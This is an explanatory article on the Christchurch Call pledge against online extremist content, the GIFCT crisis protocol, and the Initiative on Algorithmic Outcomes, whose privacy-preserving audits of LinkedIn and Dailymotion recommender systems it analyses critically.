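# The Christchurch Call and its Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes

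## What the Christchurch Call asks of governments and companies

The Christchurch Call to Action is a voluntary pledge by governments and technology companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Jacinda Ardern, then prime minister of New Zealand, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched it in Paris on 15 May 2019, two months after a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The name also refers to the community of governments, companies and civil society groups that formed around the pledge. Its members first worked on getting videos of attacks taken down. They later turned to recommender systems, the software that chooses and ranks what users see, and then to AI chatbots.

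### The attack and the summit

On 15 March 2019 the gunman killed 51 members of Christchurch's Muslim community and broadcast the attack for 17 minutes on Facebook. Access Now (2019), a digital-rights organisation, puts the live audience at 200, but copies spread much further. Facebook removed about 1.5 million in the first 24 hours. It blocked 1.2 million of those at upload, and some 300,000 reached the site before the company took them down. Users kept uploading edited versions well after the attack was over, and YouTube, Twitter and Reddit also had to deal with copies. According to MFAT, New Zealand's foreign ministry, Ardern later spoke of a country "left scrambling to respond to and remove livestreamed hate".

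France and New Zealand drafted the text and settled it with the large American platforms in bilateral talks. Civil society groups were consulted late, and one of them, Access Now, received the text two working days before a consultation in Paris. That consultation took place the day before the launch and dealt only with how to carry out the pledge. Badiei (2024) recalls in *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation Should Be Governed* that the governments were by then accepting no changes.

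Some companies went a little further than the Call's text. Twitter, Facebook, Microsoft, Google and Amazon jointly promised to expressly prohibit terrorist content in their terms of use and to give users a way to report it. Facebook also announced bans of up to 30 days for users who broke its "most serious policies" even once, though Access Now complained that Facebook had not said which policies those were.

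### The 25 commitments

The Christchurch Call is three pages long. It lists five commitments for governments, seven for "online service providers" and thirteen for both together.

Governments promise to counter the causes of violent extremism through education, media literacy and efforts to reduce inequality, and to enforce existing laws against producing or spreading violent extremist content. Two further commitments are to encourage the news media to report attacks without amplifying them. The fifth is the only one that touches on new regulation, and it commits governments only to "consider appropriate action", which may mean help for small companies, voluntary industry standards, or rules "consistent with a free, open and secure internet".

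The companies' commitments are more concrete. They agree to prevent the upload and spread of terrorist and violent extremist content, including by "immediate and permanent removal", and to act at once on the risk of livestreaming. They also agree to publish their rules, enforce them in a way that respects human rights, offer users an appeal, and report regularly on how much content they detect and remove. Finally, they agree to work together, for instance through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that four companies founded in 2017 to share information on terrorist content.

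Besides removing content, companies commit to reviewing algorithms that "may drive users towards and/or amplify terrorist and violent extremist content" and to making changes where this happens. A matching joint commitment by governments and companies covers "trusted information sharing about the effects of algorithmic and other processes". Neither commitment gives outsiders the right to inspect a platform's algorithms. Each company reviews its own system, and any reporting mechanism must not compromise trade secrets. Governments and researchers therefore had to rely on a platform's own account of whether it had kept its commitment. The Call's Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, announced in 2022, arose from this problem.

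The joint commitments cover research, cooperation with police, help for smaller platforms, respect for human rights, and a role for civil society. The most practical is to coordinate a rapid response after an attack, perhaps through "a shared crisis protocol".

### Who belongs, and what belonging means

Seventeen governments, the European Commission and eight companies supported the Call at its launch. Another 32 countries and international organisations joined in September 2019, bringing the total to 58 by MFAT's count. The United States declined to join in May 2019 under President Trump, but joined two years later under President Biden. By July 2024 the community consisted of 56 governments, 19 online service providers, 12 partner organisations and more than 50 civil society organisations, according to figures that Badiei quotes.

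The United States was still a signatory in October 2024, but its position under the second Trump administration is less certain. The pledge has no procedure for leaving, so a government can stop taking part without announcing it. There is also no penalty for breaking a commitment, and no outside body rules on whether anyone has. Reputation, regular meetings and knowing whom to call in an emergency seem to hold the arrangement together.

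The founders later tried to make up for their early treatment of civil society. In late 2019, New Zealand agreed to the formation of the Christchurch Call Advisory Network. Through it, rights groups, violence-prevention organisations, researchers and representatives of affected communities advise on whether governments and companies are keeping their promises, but the network cannot compel them to do so.

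### How the crisis protocol works

Ardern unveiled the shared crisis protocol at the UN in September 2019. RNZ (2019), New Zealand's public broadcaster, described it as a set of expectations about whom to contact after another attack like Christchurch. OpenGov Asia reported that it also includes common thresholds for action and standards of transparency. The protocol connects to similar ones at GIFCT and the European Union. In a paper for GIFCT (2022) comparing these arrangements, New Zealand officials described the Call's protocol as the only mechanism through which most governments outside the EU could start a collective response.

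GIFCT handles the technical side. Under its present rules, which date from September 2025, a response to footage made by an attacker goes as follows:

1. GIFCT and its member companies pick up signs of an attack and tell one another what they know. They did this for 113 violent incidents in 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026).
2. They establish whether the attacker or an accomplice produced material, such as a livestream of murder or attempted murder. Governments using the Call's protocol ask in addition how fast the material is spreading, how many countries and services it may affect, and whether ordinary procedures could cope.
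3. GIFCT's Operating Board takes a formal decision to activate. GIFCT then alerts its members and the governments concerned.
4. A company that finds the footage on its service computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, which is a number derived from the image or video. Nobody can easily rebuild the picture from the number. The company adds the hash to a shared database without passing on the footage or any user's data.
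5. Other companies compute hashes for new uploads and compare them with the database. When one matches, the company sends the item to a human reviewer and decides under its own rules what to do with it.

Adding a hash to the database does not remove anything from another company's site. A single video can also need many hashes, because people crop, caption and re-record it to get past the filters. At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes for about 408,000 visually or textually distinct items. The Christchurch attack accounted for 90,772 hashes, and an attack in Louisville, Kentucky, for three.

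### Buffalo, May 2022

On 14 May 2022 a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and streamed the attack on Twitch, Amazon's live video service. The shooting began at 2:30 pm, according to the ADL, an American organisation that tracks extremism. Twitch cut the stream within two minutes of the first violence. GIFCT activated its Content Incident Protocol, then its highest level of response, at 4:52 pm, nearly two and a half hours after the shooting began.

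The case met all four criteria in GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022): an ongoing terrorist or mass violence event, video by the perpetrator or an accomplice, a depiction of murder or attempted murder, and an appearance on a member's platform. GIFCT alerted its members, the US government and its own advisory committee, and opened the database to hashes of the footage. By the time it closed the activation at 6:31 pm the next day, members had added hashes of about 740 distinct images and 130 distinct videos. Companies could keep adding hashes after that, and by the end of 2025 there were 46,280 for Buffalo.

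GIFCT acknowledged two gaps in its coverage. It had announced in 2021 that it would add hashes for attackers' manifestos in PDF form and for web addresses where terrorist material was available, but neither was ready. The lack of hashes for web addresses mattered a good deal, because a user could post a link on a large platform to a copy on a site outside GIFCT. Tech Policy Press reported that one such link to the video was shared more than 12,000 times on Facebook before its removal. Members also differed over what to take down. Fortune (2022) reported that Twitter first said that posting the attacker's material to condemn it or give context might not break its rules, then announced a day after the attack that it was removing the videos.

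There is little independent evidence on whether the response had become faster since 2019. The best evidence is the two-minute cut-off of the Buffalo livestream, compared with 17 minutes of uninterrupted broadcast from Christchurch. But that was one company acting on its own service, more than two hours before the shared protocol was activated, and a single viewer's recording is enough for copies to spread. In the Counter Extremism Project's *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online*, Hany Farid, a digital-forensics researcher at Berkeley and adviser to the project, said that millions had watched and shared the video, and saw the same failure as in 2019. GIFCT's own figures cannot settle the matter because, as GIFCT acknowledges, the number of distinct items does not show how often people uploaded or viewed them. Three years after the pledge, the New Zealand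 officials' paper was still suggesting work on suitable metrics.

The same paper welcomed how rare activations were, and conceded that the protocols had led to few coordinated takedowns. Activations have since become more common. GIFCT opened hash sharing for 13 attacks from 2019 to the end of 2025, and its *Incident Response Activity* lists ten activations of the equivalent kind between January and early November 2026. GIFCT redesigned its categories in 2025, so some of the rise may reflect the new rules, but the protocols are clearly getting far more use than their designers expected.

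### Objections to the pledge

The text never defines "terrorist and violent extremist content". Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, liked the demand for more transparency from companies but worried about how various governments would define the terms. Access Now gave the example of Jordan, which supports the Call and had prosecuted journalists under its terrorism laws for critical reporting. Access Now also objected that "online service providers" could include companies that only run the internet's infrastructure, and that upload filters cannot judge context. Context matters because the same clip may be posted as propaganda or as evidence.

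The Trump administration had a related reason for staying out in 2019. Officials cited "constitutional concerns", meaning the protection of free speech. DFRLab's *The Christchurch Call and the Failure of U.S. Leadership* (2019) responded that the document contains no government-mandated speech codes and subjects all action to human rights. That seems to be a correct reading of the text, but it does not quite answer York, because a company can remove lawful speech under its own terms of service without a government order.

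In practice, GIFCT has supplied much of the missing definition. Its database originally covered only groups on the UN's sanctions list for Al-Qaida and ISIL. It now also classifies material by behaviour, under criteria meant to cover severe cases on which members broadly agree. These criteria are narrower than some national laws. Still, about three quarters of the behavioural labels are for glorification of terrorist acts, surely the category where judgement matters most, and only 2% are for imminent credible threats. Members have given feedback on just 2% of all hashes. Most of that feedback agrees with the original label, but members chose which hashes to comment on, so it is weak evidence about the other 98%.

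Enforcement is more contentious. The Advisory Network surveyed signatories and wrote reports on how well member states were complying. Senior people in governments and companies objected, and the Network heard that some countries would refuse to deal with it if it published the reports. A majority of its members voted to shelve them. The Internet Governance Project (2023), a research group at Georgia Tech, resigned from the Network over this, saying the process offered "only the appearance of accountability and input, not the reality".

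Rachel Wolbers, a former employee of Meta's Oversight Board, argues in *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding* (2024) that the Call should stay voluntary. She writes that democratic governments cannot easily ban speech that is awful but lawful, and that no national regulator can control what crosses its borders. She also argues that companies have more reason to take a common process seriously if they help to pay for it. This is a good argument for having a pledge alongside the law, but a much weaker one for leaving compliance reports unpublished, since publishing them would have required no new powers.

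In October 2024, a year into the war in Gaza, the Advisory Network complained that governments, technology companies and others had acted inconsistently with the Call. CPN-PREV's *Christchurch Call Advisory Network’s Public Statement Marking One Year of War* (2024) quotes a personal statement by Dia Kayyali, one of the Network's founding co-chairs, that went further. Kayyali accused signatory companies of having helped to automate "the silencing and mass killing of Palestinians", and said that signatories including the United States, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had contravened the Call's commitment to human rights.

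The Call commits signatories to avoid contributing, "directly or indirectly", to adverse human rights impacts "through business activities". That wording extends beyond online content, although one could object that the Call was never meant to govern military alliances or cloud contracts and that, as Kayyali acknowledged, neither Israel nor Hamas has signed it. Whether any of the named companies contributed to such impacts depends on the facts of particular contracts and moderation decisions, which nobody at the Call has the authority to investigate.

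## How outside researchers were given access to recommender systems

The Christchurch Call left companies to review their own recommender systems. A recommender system learns what a user engages with, shows more of it, and then learns from the user's response to what it showed. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022) feared that this loop could lead some people into ever narrower and more extreme material, because users already have a slight tendency to share messages that are angry or that attack political opponents. They raised this concern in *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, a paper for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that brings together AI experts. Researchers outside the companies did not have the data to test whether the loop has this effect.

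### Why studies from outside fall short

The outside studies that Knott and colleagues reviewed contradict one another. Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) ran automated accounts on YouTube that followed recommended links, and some that started on "alt-lite" channels ended up on "alt-right" ones. Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) used YouTube's public data interface and found that recommendations led towards moderate channels instead. Both methods largely missed the personalisation that is central to a recommender system, because the automated accounts had hardly any viewing history and the interface showed only what YouTube would recommend to an anonymous visitor.

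Studies of real people have other problems. Volunteers who let researchers log their browsing probably include few people on their way into extremism. Clément Henin, a specialist in explaining algorithms, said in AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* that only auditing enthusiasts will install a browser plug-in for the purpose. Wolfowicz and colleagues (2021) came closer to a proper experiment. They asked young adults in East Jerusalem, all new to Twitter, to open accounts, and had a randomly chosen group withhold the information that Twitter would normally use to start its recommendations. After four months the two groups did not differ overall in how radicalised they were, although some differences depended on the kind of social network a person had. The sample was small, and the researchers could not ensure that everyone followed the instructions.

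Companies can do much better, because they routinely run A/B tests, in which they assign users at random to different versions of a recommender system and compare what the groups do. Because the assignment is random, a consistent difference between large groups must come from the recommender system. Twitter published one such comparison in 2021. Huszár and colleagues compared over 46 million users of Twitter's ranking algorithm with 11 million who saw tweets in reverse chronological order, and found that the algorithm often more than doubled a user's chance of seeing political tweets. It generally amplified far-left and far-right politicians less than moderate ones. This is only partly reassuring, because a small minority moving towards extremism would barely show in an average over millions of users.

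### From a proposal to a partnership

GPAI's experts wanted companies to use these internal methods to study extremism. *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and Pedreschi, 2021) proposed "fact-finding studies", and the 2022 report worked out the details. Outside researchers would sign non-disclosure agreements and settle the design with a company's engineers, lawyers and managers. They would register the plan in advance, so that the company could not report only the results it liked. Some of them would work inside the company during the study, and the researchers and company would publish the findings together.

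Choosing what to measure was harder, because platforms remove terrorist content as soon as they find it, which leaves little to study. The experts suggested also measuring engagement with related material such as hate speech, or using old logs that still contained terrorist content the company had identified only later.

In July 2022 a GIFCT working group proposed three pilots, including the GPAI study. Some members worried about users' privacy, mainly about what the researchers inside the company would see. They recognised that publishing averages over large groups posed little danger. The group had no company engineers, so its members could discuss technical obstacles only second-hand.

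Twitter was the most willing company. In talks that the New Zealand government arranged, it informally offered to run the GPAI study as part of a project it had announced in January 2022 with OpenMined. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops open-source software for privacy-enhancing technologies, which are methods for answering questions from data without exposing the data. The talks lapsed, but OpenMined's work with Twitter led to the Initiative, according to OpenMined's *Syft featured in Guide on PETs in Official Statistics*.

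At its 2021 summit, the Christchurch Call set up a group on algorithms, partly to establish which research methods "can safely be used" without giving away trade secrets. In July 2022, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and her British counterpart jointly promised "research pilots". Ardern announced the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes in New York on 20 September 2022. The partners were New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft, with OpenMined to write the software. RNZ's *PM Jacinda Ardern announces initiative to research social media algorithms* (2022) pointed out that Facebook and Google were missing.

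*Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (Hearn, 2022) reproduced the official announcement for the American Chamber of Commerce in New Zealand. The partners expected to spend about US$1.5 million over nine months. OpenMined would build the software, test it on synthetic data, and then let trusted partners use it on real data. The stated aim was to make it easier for researchers to find out how algorithms were affecting people, not to answer that question within the project.

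It is not entirely clear who paid for the project. New Zealand's Cabinet approved NZ$917,000, and Microsoft (2022) pledged US$500,000. Together, these cover about two thirds of the budget at the exchange rate of the time. The Cabinet paper, in DPMC's *Christchurch Call Research Partnership* (2022), described the project as jointly funded with the US government, Twitter and Microsoft, but RNZ named only New Zealand and Microsoft as funders. The announcement said Twitter provided the proof of concept and gave no figure for the United States.

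### How a researcher queries data without seeing them

The first phase ended on 11 November 2023. By then four outside researchers had sent queries to LinkedIn and to Dailymotion, a French video platform. They used PySyft, OpenMined's software for running a researcher's code on data that stay with their owner. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, and a case study titled *OpenMined* in the UK government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques describe the procedure:

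1. The company sets up a PySyft server on its own cloud infrastructure and loads the data onto it. The raw data never leave.
2. The company gives the researcher mock data, which have the same structure as the real data but do not expose them.
3. The researcher writes an analysis in Python, a common programming language, and tests it on the mock data.
4. The researcher submits the code, along with the research question and an explanation of how the code will answer it.
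5. The company reviews the proposal and approves or refuses it.
6. If the company approves, the server runs the code on the real data and sends back only the result, such as a table of averages.

The researchers had difficulty writing code for data they could not see. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that LinkedIn's mock data were smaller than the real data and followed a bell curve with few outliers, while the real values had long tails and many outliers. Analyses therefore ran into unforeseen problems on the real data, and the researchers had to send further requests just to learn what the data looked like. Wagh and colleagues still think that nobody could have got a query to work without the mock data.

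The older ways of giving researchers access have drawbacks. A company can build a special-purpose interface, but it then decides in advance which kinds of question the interface will answer, and it can cite cost as a reason not to add others. It can invite researchers into a secure room, but only those who can travel there and accept the company's rules can take part. Or it can use a data clean room, a controlled environment that stays open for a fixed period, but the company then deletes all data and code, which makes the study hard to repeat. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* adds that these arrangements place considerable legal liability on researchers, and that PySyft avoids this because they never see the underlying data.

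OpenMined is describing its own product here and slightly overstates the contrast. PySyft also reaches a company's systems through interfaces, and someone at the company still has to connect them and decide what data to load. But PySyft does give researchers more freedom in their analysis, since they can write any Python code that the company is prepared to run. It also partly addresses the GIFCT group's worry, because researchers no longer need to look at users' records.

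### Two ways of controlling what leaves the server

Remote execution alone does not protect users' privacy. A researcher could submit code that prints a user's record, or run two queries that look harmless but together reveal what a user did. Suppose one query returns the number of people who saw a certain post, 412, and another returns the number who saw it excluding Anna, 411. The researcher now knows that Anna saw it. LinkedIn and Dailymotion guarded against such leaks in different ways.

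Dailymotion relied on its data governance team, which reviewed each query by hand before approving it, according to Wagh and colleagues. The UK government's *OpenMined* case study gives a different impression, since it describes all results from both platforms as protected by differential privacy. Wagh and colleagues are probably right, because their account is more specific and they include the people who wrote the technical report on the audits. However, they too describe one of the Dailymotion statistics as differentially private.

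LinkedIn relied mainly on mathematics. It required researchers to write their queries with OpenDP, an open-source library for differential privacy, because PySyft has none built in, as OpenMined's *Getting Started with Differential Privacy in PySyft* explains. Differential privacy limits how much any published result can reveal about one person. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one person's data are missing from D′. A randomised method M of answering a question is differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

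P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S],

and if the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The smaller epsilon (ε) is, the less an answer can reveal about whether that person is in the data. When epsilon is 0.5, no answer can be more than about 1.65 times as likely with the person's data as without them.

For a count, the usual method is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The scale, which sets how widely the noise spreads, equals the sensitivity divided by epsilon, where sensitivity is the most that one person's data can change the true count.

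The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from LinkedIn. Suppose a researcher wants to count the rows of a log that contain a job advertisement. If each user accounts for at most one row, the sensitivity is 1, and with an epsilon of 0.5 the noise has a scale of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The reported count will then be within about 6 of the true count 95% of the time. If one user can contribute up to 20 rows, and the company wants to protect all of a user's rows together, the sensitivity rises to 20 and the scale to 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40, so the margin grows to about 120. That hardly matters if the true count is 50,000, but it would make a count of 200 almost useless. This could seriously limit research on extremist content, which is rare on most platforms.

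The company could keep the scale at 2 and protect single rows instead. The guarantee for a user with 20 rows would then weaken to an epsilon of 10, so an answer could be about 22,000 times as likely with that user's data as without it.

Privacy loss also adds up across queries, so data owners speak of a privacy budget. Four queries with an epsilon of 0.5 each use up a budget of 2. Damien Desfontaines's blog *Ted is writing things* lists real examples. In one data release, each statistic has an epsilon of 0.44 and a user can affect up to six statistics a day, which adds up to 2.64 for a single day of that user's data. Google's Environmental Insights Explorer, which publishes statistics on how people travel, has an epsilon of 2 for a week of a user's data. An epsilon is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of a user's data it covers.

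For LinkedIn, the accounts by the people who supplied the tools (OpenDP, and Wagh and colleagues) give neither the epsilon nor the unit of protection. OpenDP explains that each of the roughly 70 million rows represented the top-ranked post in a user's feed during one session, so somebody who opened LinkedIn 20 times would presumably appear in 20 rows. LinkedIn may have protected whole users or only single sessions. OpenDP also reports that LinkedIn's data managers set a budget for each query, but neither account states whether these budgets counted towards an overall limit.

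A reviewer can release exact figures and stop a query that would expose a trade secret, but may well miss a pair of queries like the ones about Anna. Differential privacy handles such combinations automatically, but makes the results somewhat less accurate. The UK case study presents manual control as a way for organisations to get used to the technology, and automatic control as the way to handle more requests. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022) had separately proposed a design in which platforms support outside audits and differential privacy protects their users, so the idea does not depend on OpenMined's software.

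### What the company still controls

The obvious weakness of the design is that the company chooses the data and can refuse any question. Beers and Toner acknowledge that owners have had this right in every deployment so far. Researchers also cannot check whether the data are complete. If a company left out a month of unfavorable data, the code would still run and return a misleading answer. Beers and Toner mention that future versions could include checks to stop a company from deleting logs or swapping the audited model for another. There is no evidence that LinkedIn or Dailymotion did any of this, but an audit should not depend on the good faith of the company being audited.

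Beers and Toner nevertheless argue that companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing access. This seems broadly right about privacy but less convincing about trade secrets, because differential privacy hides one person's contribution to a result, while a company may consider the result itself secret. Even with enough noise to conceal a single user, a competitor could still see how strongly an algorithm favours one kind of post.

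Knott and colleagues welcomed the Initiative but doubted that research had to wait for it, because Huszár and colleagues had managed without such software and lawmakers needed evidence soon. Knott and colleagues also expected that researchers would still have to talk to a company's engineers, for instance to learn how its systems recognise extremist material. What OpenMined built also differs from what GPAI proposed. Researchers with remote access to a log can see what users saw, but they can determine what the recommender system caused only if the company assigned users to different versions at random or if they find another sound basis for comparison.

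The researchers' independence is also open to question. They were outsiders to LinkedIn and Dailymotion, but the technical report on the audits has four authors, all of whom appear as OpenMined staff or affiliates in Wagh and colleagues' later paper. This does not discredit their analysis, but it makes the pilot a weaker test of whether someone unconnected to OpenMined could use the system unaided. According to the UK case study, PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help.

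The New Zealand columnist Gordon Campbell raised a more political objection in Scoop's *On How The Christchurch Call Serves Big Tech* (2022). He argued that companies could use what they learned about how algorithms draw people into extremist content to draw them towards advertising. He also thought the research might help Google in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case before the US Supreme Court about whether its algorithms had helped radicalise the terrorists who attacked Paris in 2015. Any finding that users' own choices mattered would help Google's defence.

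The legal worry did not materialize, because the Supreme Court disposed of the case in May 2023, six months before the first phase of the Initiative ended. The commercial worry also seems weak, since companies already run A/B tests on far richer data than they would show to an outsider.

Microsoft's role is more open to criticism. It contributed about a third of the planned budget, and it owns LinkedIn, whose managers set the privacy budget for the queries. Knott and colleagues suspected that Microsoft also wanted to try out the software for other parts of its business. However, New Zealand contributed a similar amount, and PySyft is open source and free for anyone to use, so Microsoft was not funding a private tool. A voluntary pilot also needs a willing platform, and a funder's own subsidiary is a natural candidate.

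It remains unsettled who should choose the questions once the pilot is over. In *The Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (2023), their outline for a session at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), New Zealand officials were still asking what ethical frameworks should govern the tools. Beers and Toner look to a bill in the US Congress, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to provide internal information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. PySyft could work under such a law much as it did in the pilot, except that the company would lose its veto.

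## What the audits of LinkedIn and Dailymotion found

LinkedIn and Dailymotion could refuse any question in the pilot, and the questions they approved were fairly tame. The researchers looked at which industries LinkedIn's posts came from, how Dailymotion's algorithms treated suggestive videos, and what share of each platform's recommendations went to its most popular items. None of the reported queries concerned terrorist content or radicalisation.

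Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia published the results in a technical report, *AI Transparency in Practice*, in October 2024, almost a year after the first phase ended. The November 2025 paper by Wagh and colleagues also describes the audits in some detail.

### The data

The LinkedIn dataset had roughly 70 million rows, each containing the top-ranked post from one session. The researchers sorted the rows into 18 industry categories and also used data about education and exposure to job advertisements. Dailymotion supplied 10 million records of video recommendations. According to Beers and Toner, these records linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm had recommended it.

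According to the UK government's case study *OpenMined*, one researcher first produced descriptive statistics for both platforms, and the others built their projects on them.

The LinkedIn log leaves out everything below the first post, so nobody could have learned from the data whether an algorithm tended to put inflammatory posts in third place.

### Industries on LinkedIn

Wagh and colleagues compared each industry's share of LinkedIn posts with its share of US employment, using figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Technology, finance and law had a share of posts two to three times their share of jobs, while service industries and government were underrepresented by a similar factor. They give no margins of error, but differences this large in a dataset of this size are probably not due to privacy noise.

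It is much less clear that the algorithm caused them. Wagh and colleagues present the result as a sign that their system can uncover "subtle algorithmic biases", but they also call it a skew in who takes part in the platform. The second description seems better, since lawyers presumably post on a professional networking site more than bus drivers do. To isolate the algorithm's effect, the researchers would have needed to compare the posts it ranked first with all the posts it could have chosen. American employment is also a doubtful baseline unless most of the users in the log were American, and the researchers do not say which countries the log covered.

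The accounts also differ on what the researchers studied. OpenMined describes this part of the work as an analysis of how LinkedIn's algorithms distribute job postings across industries, while the published comparison covers posts in general. Wagh and colleagues mention the question of how the choice of algorithm affected job advertisements, but they report no separate answer.

### Suggestive videos on Dailymotion

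Dailymotion gives videos an internal "suggestiveness score", which combines signals of violence and sexual content. The researchers plotted this score against view counts for each of three recommendation algorithms, which Wagh and colleagues call A, B and C. Algorithm A, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos across the full range of scores. B and C recommended only videos that scored below 0.5.

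Wagh and colleagues suspect that Dailymotion deliberately kept suggestive videos out of B and C, to protect advertisers' brands or to comply with regulations. That is plausible, since a sharp cut-off rarely arises by accident. But Dailymotion's engineers could presumably have confirmed it easily, which supports Knott and colleagues' expectation that researchers would still need to talk to a company's staff.

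Beers and Toner summarise the same study differently, writing that Dailymotion's algorithms "do not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content". Both accounts can be true, because algorithm A could recommend suggestive videos without recommending them disproportionately. However, neither paper gives the numbers needed to check this, such as suggestive videos' share of Dailymotion's catalogue and of its recommendations. View counts cannot replace those numbers, because a video can also get views from searches and links on other sites.

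### How concentrated the recommendations were

The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists usually apply to incomes. It is 0 when every item gets the same number of recommendations, and close to 1 when a single item out of very many gets them all. For n items with recommendation counts x₁ to xₙ and a mean count of m, the coefficient is

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs i, j) ÷ (2n²m).

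Suppose a platform recommends four videos 1, 1, 2 and 16 times, a mean of 5. There are 16 pairs, counting both orders and each video paired with itself, and the gaps between their counts add up to 92. The coefficient is therefore 92 ÷ (2 × 16 × 5) = 0.575. If one video had received all 20 recommendations, the coefficient would have been 0.75, the highest value possible with four videos.

Wagh and colleagues report these results, with none for Dailymotion's algorithm C:

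| Algorithm | Gini coefficient | Share going to the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, AI ranker | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% |
| LinkedIn, traditional ranker | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% |
| Dailymotion, algorithm A | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% |
| Dailymotion, algorithm B | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% |

The gap between Dailymotion's two algorithms is far larger than the margins of error. But algorithm B worked with a narrower selection of videos, so the gap does not establish that algorithm A concentrates attention more than B would on the same videos.

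LinkedIn's two rankers are harder to tell apart. Their ranges overlap, and Wagh and colleagues do not explain what the margins represent. If they are standard errors, a difference of 0.03 could easily be chance. If they are 95% confidence intervals, the evidence for a real difference is borderline. Wagh and colleagues also do not say whether LinkedIn assigned users to the two rankers at random. If it did not, the difference might come from the users.

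The coefficient of 0.68 reported for algorithm A is also possible but surprisingly low, given that a tenth of the videos get 75% of the recommendations. That share implies a coefficient of at least 0.65, and the minimum is reached only if recommendations are spread evenly within the top tenth and evenly within the rest. Popularity online is normally much more uneven, with a few hits far ahead of everything else. Under a Pareto distribution, a common model for such data, a top-tenth share of 75% implies a coefficient of about 0.78. Perhaps the researchers grouped the data differently for the two calculations.

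### Whether the two platforms can be compared

OpenMined's summary concludes that LinkedIn's algorithm distributes content more evenly than Dailymotion's, since LinkedIn's figure of 0.31 is much lower than Dailymotion's 0.68. But the two platforms' logs are of different kinds, so the gap may have little to do with the algorithms.

A LinkedIn feed draws heavily on a user's own contacts, so different people will see different posts under almost any ranking, whereas Dailymotion can recommend the same popular video to everyone. The LinkedIn data also cover only first-ranked posts, and a log in which most posts appear just once will look very equal whatever the algorithm does.

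The coefficient also depends on whether the researchers counted items that the platform never recommended. Adding four such videos to the example above raises it from 0.575 to about 0.79, even though the platform's behaviour is the same. Wagh and colleagues do not say how they treated these items. It is also unclear what they counted on LinkedIn, since OpenMined writes of content distributed "across users" while the other figures concern videos.

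Even a sound comparison would provide little evidence about safety, because a platform that spread its recommendations evenly over thousands of extremist accounts would have a low Gini coefficient.

### What the pilot did not test

The suggestiveness score is the closest the reported work came to studying extremism, but the connection is loose. The score combines violence with sexual content, so a high value could come from a bedroom scene or from footage of an attack. LinkedIn was an even less promising place to look, since a professional network is unlikely to contain much terrorist propaganda.

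The researchers also did not report how individual users' recommendations changed over time, so their findings do not address the worry that feeds become more and more extreme. The first phase produced no evidence on two subjects that the Call wanted to understand, according to the outline for the 2023 IGF session: "the risk of radicalisation to violence" and whether attempts to draw people away from extremism work.

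Part of the difficulty is that platforms do not hold all the relevant data. In *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Andrew Trask, OpenMined's executive director, described a similar problem with mental health, where platforms know what they showed people and medical institutions know who became ill. He argued that privacy-enhancing technologies could analyse both sets of data together without moving either. A study of radicalisation would need something similar, perhaps with records from violence-prevention programmes, but the pilot analysed only what LinkedIn and Dailymotion had loaded. According to OpenMined, the technical report suggested adding other data sources to study real-world effects.

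The partners promised in 2022 to build and test tools, and they did. Outsiders got usable answers from private data held by LinkedIn and Dailymotion. This was an achievement, but it did not help answer whether recommender systems radicalise people.

### What became of Twitter's part

Twitter had seemed the natural place to study politics and extremism. *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML* describes Twitter's plan with OpenMined. Outside researchers would first use synthetic data to replicate Twitter's study of political amplification, and Twitter hoped to let them use the real data later. When Ardern announced the Initiative in September 2022, Vijaya Gadde, who led Twitter's legal and policy work, called OpenMined's technology "a key building block" in a statement quoted by RNZ (2022).

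Elon Musk bought Twitter five weeks later, on 27 October 2022. The Spinoff's *‘Unknown territory’* noted that Gadde was one of the first people he fired. He also dismissed people from the machine-learning ethics team, which had driven the work with OpenMined. In *What does Elon Musk’s Twitter takeover mean for the Christchurch Call?*, Luczak-Roesch (2022) wrote that the entire team New Zealand had planned to work with was gone, and thought the project was unlikely to go ahead. The NZ Herald reported Macron as saying that Musk had confirmed Twitter would stay in the Call, but membership did not oblige the company to open its data.

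Luczak-Roesch was too pessimistic about the Initiative as a whole but apparently right about Twitter. Later accounts are inconsistent about Twitter's involvement. Trask told the Senate forum in November 2023 that OpenMined had worked with "X/Twitter" as well as LinkedIn and Dailymotion to deploy its system, and Beers and Toner also mention a collaboration with Twitter. But neither account describes a Twitter dataset, query or finding, and the UK case study counts only two deployments, at Dailymotion and LinkedIn. The most likely explanation is that Trask, Beers and Toner were including work that began before the sale, which has no documented result.

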